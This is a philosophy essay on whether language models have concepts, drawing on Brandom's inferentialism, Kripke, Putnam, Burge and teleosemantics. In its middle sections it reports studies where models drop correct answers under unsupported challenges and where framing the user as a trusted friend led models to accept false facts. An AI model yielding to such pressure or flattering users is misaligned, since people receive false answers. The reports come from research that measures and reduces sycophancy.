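Brandom uses commitment and entitlement to distinguish several sorts of inference. The step from "Ravi has arthritis" to "Ravi has something wrong with a joint" preserves commitment, because anyone committed to the premise is committed to the conclusion. The step from a stiff, swollen knee to arthritis preserves only entitlement, and new information can cancel it. Similarly, a red sunrise is a reason to expect a storm, but a rising barometer may cancel it. Incompatibility yields a stricter relation. If I(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p, then

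p entails q if and only if I(q) ⊆ I(p)

If p entails q, everything that rules out q also rules out p. For example, whatever rules out joint trouble rules out arthritis. The reverse fails, because "The only thing wrong with Ravi's joints is a sprain" rules out arthritis but not joint trouble.

### Rules and regular behaviour

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and define a function called "quus":

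x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Any finite record of use fits many rules. Suppose a person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says the right answer is 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum the person has done before but gives 5 for this one. The same problem arises for other words. Everything people have written about arthritis so far also fits a concept that covers arthritis in people born before 2030 and sprains in people born later.

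Kripke rejects the reply that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. A disposition to forget to carry the one does not make the resulting answers correct. The objection also applies to language models, even though researchers can find out exactly what a model is disposed to produce by running it on any sum that fits in its input. If it produces 115 for 68 + 57, its weights explain why, but they do not settle whether it added wrongly or followed some other rule correctly.

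Brandom uses the name "regularism" for the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. It fails, he thinks, because it leaves no room for a difference between what people do and what they ought to do. Nor can people consult an explicit rule at every step, since they would need further rules for applying it. He locates the norms in what people do when they treat each other's performances as correct or incorrect. (Other philosophers look for norms in the function of an internal state.)

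But people have made only finitely many corrections, and those fit many rules too. Brandom avoids this problem by declining to reduce norms to behaviour of any kind, including corrections. On his view, though, no list of what a human or machine speaker has done proves which norm the speaker is following. The quus argument therefore cannot exclude language models by itself. Excluding them requires a relevant difference between models and people.

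### Whether models take part in the practice

Sambrotta's *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026) and the article it defends both hold that language models conform to patterns of good inference without following norms of inference. A chat model can offer reasons, reply to challenges and retract claims on request. Sambrotta counts all this as simulated assertion, because the model cannot undertake the commitments that go with asserting something. Treating the model as a spokesperson does not help, since in an ordinary chat nobody can clearly identify a person responsible for the content. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise argues that a model does not keep score, even though its output prompts people to do so.

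Much of Sambrotta's case rests on how models learn. Adults who correct a child treat the child as answerable for what the child said, and Sambrotta thinks this helps to create the norms. Training, by contrast, teaches a model which words typically follow others. Taking this to describe everything a trained model does commits the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner identified. If a model changes its conclusions appropriately whenever a premise changes, Sambrotta needs a further argument that it is still not following a norm.

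In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) see a good match between language models and Brandom's theory. Brandom emphasises material inferences, such as the step from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit", which are good because of what the words mean, not their logical form. Models learn such inferences from how words are used, without programmed rules of logic. They learn "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, which suits a theory that does not separate truths of meaning from other truths. Arai and Tsugawa also regard negative feedback in training as a normative sanction, like the disapproval that corrects human speakers.

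Brandom distinguishes hyperinferentialism, the view that inferences between sentences are enough to determine content, from his own strong inferentialism, which also counts applying "red" on seeing something red and acting on that judgment. He accepts hyperinferentialism for logic but finds it extremely implausible for words like "red". Arai and Tsugawa concede that text-only models may fit only hyperinferentialism, though models that process images could fit the strong version. They also leave open whether models are rational agents that use concepts in reasoning, whereas Sambrotta denies that they are.

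A model could more easily qualify under a weaker understanding of the norms. *Meaning Still Not Normative* (2020) describes a proposal, which Ulf Hlobil and Matthias Kiesselbach made independently, that the norms of meaning need not guide speakers as they decide what to say. It is enough that others can appropriately assess what speakers do. Kiesselbach adds that someone who breaks a linguistic norm can still produce meaningful words, but becomes open to questioning and, depending on the answers, to justified rebuke. People already assess what models write about arthritis, so on this view a model might be subject to the norms without keeping score.

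The difficulty lies in the word "appropriately". People also judge a bathroom scale's readings right or wrong, but a scale has no concept of weight. Unlike a scale, a model can answer questions about its output, but it is hard to say what rebuking it would accomplish. Some philosophers deny that meaning is normative, and if they are right, Sambrotta's argument loses its main premise.

### Correction in training and in conversation

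Whether feedback in training is a sanction depends on what it responds to. In the method that Arai and Tsugawa describe, people compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict these preferences by minimising

L(θ) = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here r(x, y) is the score that the reward model, with weights θ, gives to answer y for prompt x. The preferred answer is y₁ and the other is y₂. The function σ turns the difference between their scores into a number between 0 and 1, and E is an average over comparisons. If both answers get the same score, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

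The formula records which answer people preferred but not why. A rater may prefer an answer because it gives good reasons or because it agrees with the rater. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, cite earlier findings that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user. A preference shifts the model's answers without giving it a reason like the one Omar gave Ann to doubt her claim.

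Sanctions of this kind could still be the beginning of norm-following, since adults praise and scold small children long before the children can give reasons. But sanctions do not make a claim correct. Arai and Tsugawa point out that a model trained on text describing apples as rainbow-coloured would probably describe them that way too, and they favour a theory on which the truth of a chat model's claims rests on consensus with the people it interacts with. Brandom distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct, so he could accept that a whole team of raters had trained a model to say something false.

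Correction within a conversation is closer to what happened between Ann and Omar. The earlier exchange is part of the model's input, so a retraction can affect everything the model writes afterwards. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) treated one model's answer as a set of commitments, then stipulated an empirical finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". This is a single case, but larger experiments have measured when models withdraw their claims.

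### Responses to sound and unsound challenges

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, put 327 questions to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. Each model answered each question once. Seventeen challengers, most of them other language models, then responded to that answer, and the model gave a final answer to each challenger. When the model's first answer was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen ended on the correct answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the first answer was wrong and the challenger was right, Qwen ended on the correct answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%.

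The two percentages would add up to about 100 for a model that yielded to a fixed share of challenges regardless of their quality, and to 200 for a model that always told sound challenges from unsound ones. They add up to 137 for Qwen and 118 for Gemma, so both were closer to yielding indiscriminately. Even this small amount of discrimination might only mean that the models were less sure of their wrong answers. Training them to answer more accurately barely changed how often they gave up correct answers.

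Shapira and colleagues tested larger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by taking multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly and adding a statement endorsing a wrong option. Models adopted the wrong option more often when the statement came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also did so more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was higher. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, so these models do not defer merely to please the reader. They respond to something like the source's entitlement to its claim, although they still give a user's unsupported word more weight than it deserves.

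Shapira and colleagues also compared the models on a set of questions where, in half the cases, the model's initial answer was wrong and the added statement was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Some of Opus 5's resistance to users was therefore a general reluctance to change its answer rather than better scorekeeping. In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users. The models then deferred less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

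A test of scorekeeping therefore needs two measurements. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines one rate for how often a model abandons a right answer for a wrong one when a user expresses unsupported doubt, and another for how often it corrects a wrong answer when given genuine evidence. The paper presents the same evidence both as a reference note and as the user's own opinion, because a good reason should count no matter who gives it.

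Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, challenged models on claims such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4, without offering evidence about them. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. In some conversations, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Several of the earlier models then accepted that the capital is Barcelona. Some of the newer models held out longer, but the researchers still found ways to make models abandon or suspend well-established claims. Because they were looking for conversations that would have this effect, their results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

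A model that withdraws a correct claim under social pressure is not tracking entitlement, since the pressure is not evidence against the claim. The model may still have the concepts involved. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about which of several lines matched another in length, but their answers did not show that they lacked the concept LENGTH. The comparison with models is imperfect, though, because Asch's participants could be embarrassed by their answers afterwards, and others could reasonably ask them to explain themselves.

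Models can learn to handle challenges better. Abbasloo and Cheng trained their two models, Qwen and Gemma, to answer a question, argue against their own answer, judge that argument and answer again. The training penalised a model equally for dropping a correct answer and for rejecting a correct challenge. When eleven frontier models challenged their answers, Qwen and Gemma gave up correct answers less often than conventionally trained versions, by averages of 25 and 36 percentage points respectively. This looks like practice in scorekeeping, although Sambrotta could reply that it only calibrates the models to a more complicated pattern.

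### What would satisfy the account

Much of what Brandom requires can be tested. Suppose a user describes a stiff, swollen knee and the chat model suggests arthritis. If the user merely asks whether it is sure, the model should stand by the suggestion and give its reasons. If the user then mentions a fall from a ladder, the model should weaken or withdraw the suggestion and any advice that depended on it, but keep the advice to rest the knee. It should also be able to work out what the user's belief in ginger implies without endorsing that belief.

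Researchers could record the results with the scheme in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies a challenged claim as maintained, softened, dropped or replaced. It separately records whether the model offered a bare assertion, reasoning, a vague appeal to authority or a named source.

Good results would show that a model can do what a scorekeeper does. Brandom's account also requires that the model be answerable for its claims, which is harder to test. If Ann concedes on Monday that Ravi only sprained his knee and tells someone on Tuesday that he has arthritis, Omar can ask her what changed. A chat model with no memory of earlier conversations can concede a point to one user and assert the opposite to the next, and its record will contain no contradiction for it to explain. Developers can give the model a memory, but for Sambrotta that would not be enough unless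 the model could also undertake commitments of its own and other people could hold it to them.

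## Reference inherited from a community of speakers

Burge's patient could not have justified his claim to have arthritis in his thigh, because arthritis occurs only in joints. On referential accounts he was still thinking about arthritis, because part of his thought referred to the disease. Since the 1970s many philosophers have held that people can borrow such reference from other speakers. If a chat model can borrow it too, it may be able to think about arthritis even though it has no joints.

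These philosophers reject descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. As externalists, they hold that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), trace a leading version of externalism to Saul Kripke's lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*.

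### False beliefs about the right thing

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they both called "water". Yet her word referred to H₂O and her double's referred to XYZ, because those were the liquids their communities had used the word for. If she had visited Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and said "That's water", she would have been wrong. When chemists later found that water is H₂O, they discovered something about the liquid people on Earth had been talking about all along.

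Kripke made a similar point about names. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, who talk about him to others, until the name reaches people who have never met him. Someone who overhears "Feynman" in a marketplace may know only that Feynman is a famous physicist. He could not tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist, but he still refers to Feynman because a chain of communication leads back to him. A speaker can refer to someone even if her only belief about him is false. In Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), a woman called Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. She knows nothing else about him, but she is still talking about Obama when she repeats the claim, doubts it or asks who he is.

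In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. He imagined a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists and fingers for years. When his thigh starts to ache, the patient fears that the arthritis has spread and tells his doctor, who explains that arthritis affects only the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. If he had been using a private concept that also covered aching thighs, the doctor would have had no mistake to correct.

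Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where everyone uses "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints, including one in the thigh. There he may be right that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has a different concept, although nothing inside his skin is different. Concepts of this kind depend on how other people use a word, so a thinker can have one with an incomplete or partly false understanding of what it refers to.

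### Whether a model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these arguments to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. Ant tracks in the sand that happened to spell the same words would not be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model that repeats Luke's sentence after being trained on it looks more like Luke than like the ants, because its use of "Peano" has a history that leads back to Peano.

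"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" responds to the argument that models' words can't refer because models receive only strings of symbols, and the shape of a symbol can't determine what it refers to. The paper grants the point about shapes. But people used the strings in the training corpus to refer to things, and that history can let a speaker's words refer even if the speaker doesn't know it. In the paper's example, a speaker named Luke is wrong about where his use of "Peano" comes from but still refers to Peano.

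Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, to show that isolation from the world is no obstacle to reference. His only contact with anyone is through a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it fluently and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy has a human brain, so most people would also assume that he has thoughts. His case suggests that a thinker can refer to things without perceiving them, but it leaves open whether a language model is a thinker.

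Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim to words. An encyclopedia contains words that refer to arthritis, even though it has no concepts. To have the concept ARTHRITIS, a model would need an internal state that takes part in its processing as a constituent of thought. Externalism may explain what such a state refers to, but it cannot establish that the model has one.

### Three routes to a shared concept

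In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked whether a medical chatbot that deals only in text could share human concepts such as RASH and HEADACHE. He argued that three existing explanations of how people share concepts through language would each extend to the chatbot. He did not extend them to models that only predict text, because he thought such models had no function concerning rashes or headaches. Grindrod notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that Butlin has since modified this position.

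The best-known explanation is deference, a disposition to correct one's use of a word so that it follows expert use. Putnam could not tell elms from beeches. If someone like him points at an elm and calls it a beech, he has made a mistake, because he uses "beech" for whatever trees the experts call beeches. Butlin imagines a chatbot that calls a marker-pen drawing on a user's skin a tattoo. The user corrects it, and it stops applying "tattoo" to such marks. He would count this as a reason to say that the chatbot has the concept TATTOO.

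Laura and François Schroeter offer another explanation. They suggest that people treat the words they hear as guaranteed to refer to the same things as their own concepts. Someone who thinks about the evening star twice has this kind of guarantee, whereas someone who thinks about Venus as the evening star and then as the morning star may need astronomy to learn that these are the same planet. Similarly, a person who learns that there is an architectural style called "prairie style" gets a concept that automatically refers to whatever the phrase refers to. A chatbot would treat its concept SHINGLES and a user's word "shingles" as guaranteed to refer to the same thing, unless the conversation made clear that the user meant roof tiles.

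Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan hold that a concept refers to what a thinker uses it to keep track of, and that people often keep track of things through what others say. Someone who cannot recognise a curlew's call can still know when curlews are nearby if a friend mentions each one. A chatbot could similarly keep track of headaches with an internal symbol that becomes active when users report them.

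Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. A system that copies words and never questions them might well satisfy the Schroeters' condition. Tracking is harder because reports must match the facts often enough, and chat models receive many messages about headaches from people who don't have one, such as novelists, students and testers. Deference is harder still, because the system has to respond differently to experts than to everyone else.

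### The intention to keep the reference

Kripke thought that a chain of communication works only if each person who picks up a name intends to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to their pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they do not refer to the emperor when they call the aardvark. If models cannot form intentions, the chain might break when it reaches them.

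Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history cannot determine what it refers to without such intentions. The history of "water" explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since people on Earth have never used the word around XYZ. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every encounter with water has also been an encounter with oxygen. Similarly, every case in the history of "arthritis" was also a case of joint disease, and of disease in general, so something else must explain why the word doesn't refer to all joint disease.

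A defender of models can reply that this is a problem about how words first get their reference. Doctors have already settled, by whatever means, that "arthritis" does not cover dislocated shoulders, and a model only has to continue that usage. But Kripke requires an intention to continue it. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

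Mandelkern and Linzen leave it open whether models have suitable intentions. They point out that small children refer to things without thinking explicitly about reference or speech communities, so the intention can't be very sophisticated. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and looks for something that could replace the intention. He thinks speakers need the intention only when they first learn a name, and that afterwards it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. The intention serves to keep later use continuous with earlier use. People can rename their pets, so continuity depends on what they intend. Developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts, and Koch argues that this design secures continuity.

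In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), Mitchell Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial. He objects that models process words as lists of numbers and cannot see a red beach ball and describe it, so they hardly use words in the same way as people. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that neither difference matters. He claims only that developers design models to continue existing practices with words, whatever the mechanism. He also points out that on Kripke's theory, speakers can use a name to refer to something they couldn't recognise.

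Koch seems right about that, but his substitute for intentions has a weakness that Green's objections do not address. Chat models can do what Kripke's aardvark owner does. If a user writes that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what Napoleon should eat, a competent model will discuss ants and termites. The model's general design cannot explain why the name refers to the aardvark in this conversation and to the emperor in the next. Something in the model's processing must distinguish the two uses, and that is closer to an intention than Koch assumes.

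Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the requirement altogether. As Millière and Buckner summarize her argument, people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and children refer competently at an early age, so mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The first comes from the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and the second is the meaning words have in the language regardless of what the speaker believes or intends. Human speech has both, while a model's output has only the second. However, if repetition is enough, it becomes harder to explain why a parrot that has learned to say "Peano" isn't referring to Peano.

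Grindrod adapts a theory from Gareth Evans, who thought Kripke had chosen the wrong intention. Evans's example was "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to follow local usage but misunderstood it and applied the name to the island, which is what it refers to now. Evans proposed that each name belongs to a practice with two kinds of participant. Producers can meet or recognise the thing named and add new information about it, while consumers use the information already in circulation. Everybody alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod defends a version without that condition, in which language models are only consumers of names. For the word "arthritis", the producers would be patients and doctors. A model that examines X-rays and records what it finds may no longer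 be purely a consumer.

### Derived meaning and new names

Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and a theory of inherited reference has to explain how those sentences get their meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, with no beliefs or intentions of their own. A photocopy of a book means what the book means, although the photocopier has no intentions. They argue that new text can get its meaning in a similar way, because the model copies individual words from meaningful text and combines them in ways that depend on what made the original text intelligible.

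Lederman and Mahowald find it much harder to explain names that a model coins itself. A model might draw a picture out of keyboard characters, name the picture's parts and then discuss them by name. No earlier speaker used those names for those things, so the model can't have borrowed the reference. They conclude that bibliotechnism can explain such cases only by becoming so complicated that it predicts less than the hypothesis that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

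Whether this is evidence of real intentions depends on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Pepp suggests that a simpler capacity to have a particular object in mind might be enough. Either way, coined names are better evidence of something like thought than borrowed ones, because nobody else's use can explain what they refer to.

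### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models lack intentions of the right kind. In their example, Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that this is what she means. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to settle which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages.

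The intentions they have in mind need not be conscious. Sita has two concepts for the word "bat", one of the mammal and one of the sports equipment, and her implicit intention consists in the first having led her to speak. They give several reasons for denying that models have anything similar. Programs break text into tokens that often do not correspond to meaningful words. The word "bat" gets the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. Developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language. Training rewards the prediction of tokens throughout.

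The claim about "bat" holds only at the first step of processing, before attention has added any context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an early language model, that found separate clusters of activations for each sense of an ambiguous word. Inferring that a model's states concern only tokens because it was trained on prediction comes close to the redescription fallacy. A model has at least part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe in Sita if one of its internal states responds to talk of flying mammals, another responds to talk of sports equipment, and the first leads it to write "bat".

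They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar and word patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights as one trained on English. They use this case against Lederman and Mahowald, arguing that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. An externalist can accept that the weights would be identical but deny that this counts against reference. The speakers in Putnam's story are also internally alike, yet their words refer to different liquids.

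Hattiangadi and Schoubye's better objection is that most effects do not represent their causes. Smoke does not refer to fire, and a state inside a model does not refer to arthritis just because arthritis is somewhere in its causal history. Externalists who don't appeal to intentions need to explain what else makes such a state a representation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that people only pretend that a model's output has meaning, though the pretence is useful and can even lead them to knowledge.

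### Whom a model defers to

Suppose Burge's patient consults a chat model and insists that the pain in his thigh is arthritis. If the model gives in and calls aching thighs arthritic, it has changed its use of the word to follow a user, whereas deference in Putnam's and Burge's sense requires it to follow rheumatologists. The experiments on challenges described earlier are discouraging, because some models gave up correct answers when challenged without evidence. Others gave more weight to sources with a better record, which is closer to deference. But those experiments mostly concerned facts, and a model that is easily swayed about facts could still use words consistently.

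Pretraining raises a different problem because it adjusts a model to whatever people write, and laypeople write much of it. Many say they have "stomach flu" when they have an infection unrelated to influenza. A model that used "flu" in the most common way would be deferring to the majority rather than to experts. Most chat models can explain that stomach flu is not influenza, so they have learned the experts' usage too. Whether they defer to experts depends on which usage guides them when they classify a new case.

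Experts sometimes use a word in more than one way. Ostertag, drawing on the philosopher Michael Weisberg, points out that a chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, but "water" can mean something stricter in an experiment sensitive to isotopes. A speaker who defers to chemists has to defer to the right use, and knowing which use is right takes some understanding of the subject.

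It is also unclear whether the model or its developers defer to the experts. If rheumatologists redefined arthritis, developers could retrain the model on new textbooks. Its use of the word would then follow the experts', but a dictionary also follows experts when its editors revise it, and we don't usually say that the dictionary defers to them. The case for deference would be stronger if the model read about the new definition and changed its classifications accordingly. At present, such a change would usually last only for the length of a conversation, unless the model had some form of memory.

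### RED and PAIN

Borrowing seems least plausible for concepts of experience. Some philosophers believe in phenomenal concepts, which a thinker can have only after undergoing the relevant experience. If PAIN is a phenomenal concept, a system that has never felt pain lacks it, and may also lack concepts that depend on it, perhaps including ARTHRITIS.

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something. Many philosophers who think that all facts are physical say that she gains a new concept and uses it to think about a fact she already knew.

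Derek Ball replied in 2009 that there are no phenomenal concepts. In her room, Mary reads and talks about red, and she defers to people who have seen it. If Burge is right, that is enough for her to have the concept that other English speakers express with "red". Defenders of phenomenal concepts can say that "red" expresses two concepts and Mary has only one of them before she leaves. But if Mary says in her room that ripe tomatoes are red, and a greengrocer outside says the same, it would be odd to hold that they have different thoughts, or that the greengrocer has two thoughts and Mary only one.

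Ball needs another explanation of what Mary learns. She may acquire an ability to recognise red, or become acquainted with it. On either view, a chat model could have the concepts RED and PAIN and still lack something that nearly every human has. Even if Ball is wrong and phenomenal concepts exist, the model might have the non-phenomenal concept that "pain" also expresses, which would be enough for it to think that arthritis is painful. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks that chains of communication are the natural way to fix the reference of names, but that a model's colour concepts get their reference from how its internal representations are organised.

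### The low price of borrowed concepts

Søgaard also suggests that reference through communicative chains may be too permissive. Martha needs only one false sentence to think about Obama. Lederman and Mahowald develop their account of derived meaning with n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word by counting which words have followed the previous few. If such a program's words refer to arthritis, we learn almost nothing about what a chat model can do from the fact that its words do too.

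An externalist can set a stricter requirement for having a concept. Putnam required competent speakers to know a stereotype, such as that tigers are striped, and some philosophers hold that people with badly defective understanding do not share the concept at all. A chat model would easily meet a requirement to know that arthritis is a disease of the joints, but so would a person who had read one line of a dictionary and could not diagnose a case.

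A borrowed concept provides a standard of correctness. Suppose a developer uses a model to flag deception in the output of other systems, and it flags every joke. If the model's concept refers to deception because people's concept does, the model is wrong about the jokes, whereas it could never be wrong if its concept referred to whatever it flagged. Putnam can think about elms and be mistaken about them, but that doesn't qualify him to survey a forest for elm disease. The developer likewise needs separate evidence that the model can tell deception from other things.

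### Evidence of a borrowed concept

For ARTHRITIS, the historical part of the account is easy to satisfy. Patients and doctors wrote much of the training text about arthritis, and their use of the word leads back to the disease. This link may become less secure as models train on more text generated by other models, since a mistake that spread widely enough could shift a word's reference, as happened with "Madagascar".

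Researchers could use the aardvark example to test continuity of reference. After a user says she has named her pet aardvark Napoleon, the model should be able to discuss the pet and the emperor in the same conversation without confusing them. When another user asks about Napoleon, the model should still answer about the emperor.

To test deference, researchers could tell a model that an international body of rheumatologists has reclassified a joint condition, and see whether the model sorts unfamiliar cases by the new rule. They could also attribute the same change to a confident patient, vary who speaks last, and check whether the model still follows the rheumatologists. The model should be able to report the patient's usage without adopting it. Researchers should invent the definitions so that the model cannot rely on remembered text.

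Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept good results on all these tests and still deny that anything inside the model refers to arthritis. To answer them, an externalist has to explain what makes an internal state represent a disease rather than merely be a distant effect of it.

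## Reference fixed by function or by structure

A state inside a chat model that becomes active when users describe arthritis has many causes. Patients fell ill, doctors wrote about them, and an algorithm adjusted the model's weights to fit the text. A theory of reference must identify which of these, if any, the state is about. According to teleosemantics, a state refers to what it has the function of tracking, which depends on the state's history. According to structural theories, reference depends on how the model's states relate to one another. Neither approach requires the model to borrow its reference from a community of speakers.

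### The problem of error

The simplest theory is that a state refers to whatever causes it. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to explain why this theory can't account for mistakes. Flies, and occasionally bees, cause a certain state in the frog's brain. According to the theory, that state refers to flies or bees, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Similarly, a state in the chat model might respond to descriptions of arthritis and sometimes to descriptions of bursitis, an inflammation of the small sacs that cushion a joint. The state would then refer to arthritis or bursitis, so it would never be wrong about a patient with bursitis.

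Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and others developed in the 1980s, separates what a state responds to from what it is supposed to respond to. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals still have hearts only because the pumping helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function. Frogs have their fly-detecting state because it led their ancestors to food, so when a bee sets it off, the state misrepresents the bee.

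Some teleosemanticists focus on how receivers use a signal. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The first call means that a leopard is present, because running up a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is there. If an antelope startles a monkey into giving that call, the call is false, however often this happens.

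Even when a state has a history of selection, people can dispute what it represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea, who thinks that frogs snap at small black flying things because such things have usually been flies or food, so a frog that snaps at a flying black pellet has made an error. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report Karen Neander's view that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects. On that view, a toad that responds to a pellet in this way represents it correctly. The same dispute arises over whether a model's state is about a disease or about the words that usually accompany it.

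### Functions that concern only words

On Shea's account, a state can get its function from learning from feedback as well as from evolution, so teleosemantics can apply to a trained model. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random while training moves the weights towards better scores, since evolution and training both favour some outcomes over others.

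In 2021 Butlin used this approach to argue that a pure text predictor cannot represent the things people write about. He inferred what a system's parts represent from what the whole system is for. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, only to continue text. Doing that well requires information about which words follow which, so on his account GPT-3 could represent the word "rash" but not rashes. By contrast, a chatbot built to triage patients succeeds only if it works out what is wrong with them. It needs states that track facts such as whether a patient has a red patch on one calf, even though it learns about the patch only from the patient's messages.

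Butlin argued that GPT-3's correct answers to many trivia questions do not show that it represented facts. True sentences about well-known facts are common, so a system that tracked only sentences would do well too. It would also repeat popular misconceptions. The fact that people used GPT-3 to find things out does not show that it represented facts either, because that use played no part in making GPT-3 what it is, just as standing on a dictionary to reach a high shelf plays no part in making it a dictionary.

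Williams gives an example in which the two possible functions lead to different verdicts. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone has heard, and nobody retrains the model. When a user asks for the capital of Poland, the model answers "Warsaw". This is a mistake if the model's task is to name capitals, but a success if its task is to predict what people write. Pretraining could not have penalised the answer, because it compares the model's prediction only with the next token in the text.

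Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, share Butlin's starting point but are more optimistic about language models. In their view, for a state to refer to something, it must carry information about that thing, and a process of selection must have given it the function of doing so. They think language models easily meet the first condition, since people who live in the world wrote the training text.

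They tentatively argue that pretraining can sometimes satisfy the selection condition too. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model with limited memory predicts text more efficiently if it tracks the situation than if it stores the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed states that track which player holds each square and uses them to predict legal moves.

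Othello is an unusually favourable case because a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas a description of a swollen knee leaves open what is wrong with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the argument probably applies only in limited domains. The argument weakens Butlin's claim that a text predictor can represent nothing but language, but it does not show that a base model has a state that refers to arthritis.

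### What human feedback selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on the training that turns a base model into a chat model. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Internal states that help produce accurate answers persist through this training because they carry information about how things are, and so they acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still make many mistakes, just as a frog can snap at many bees.

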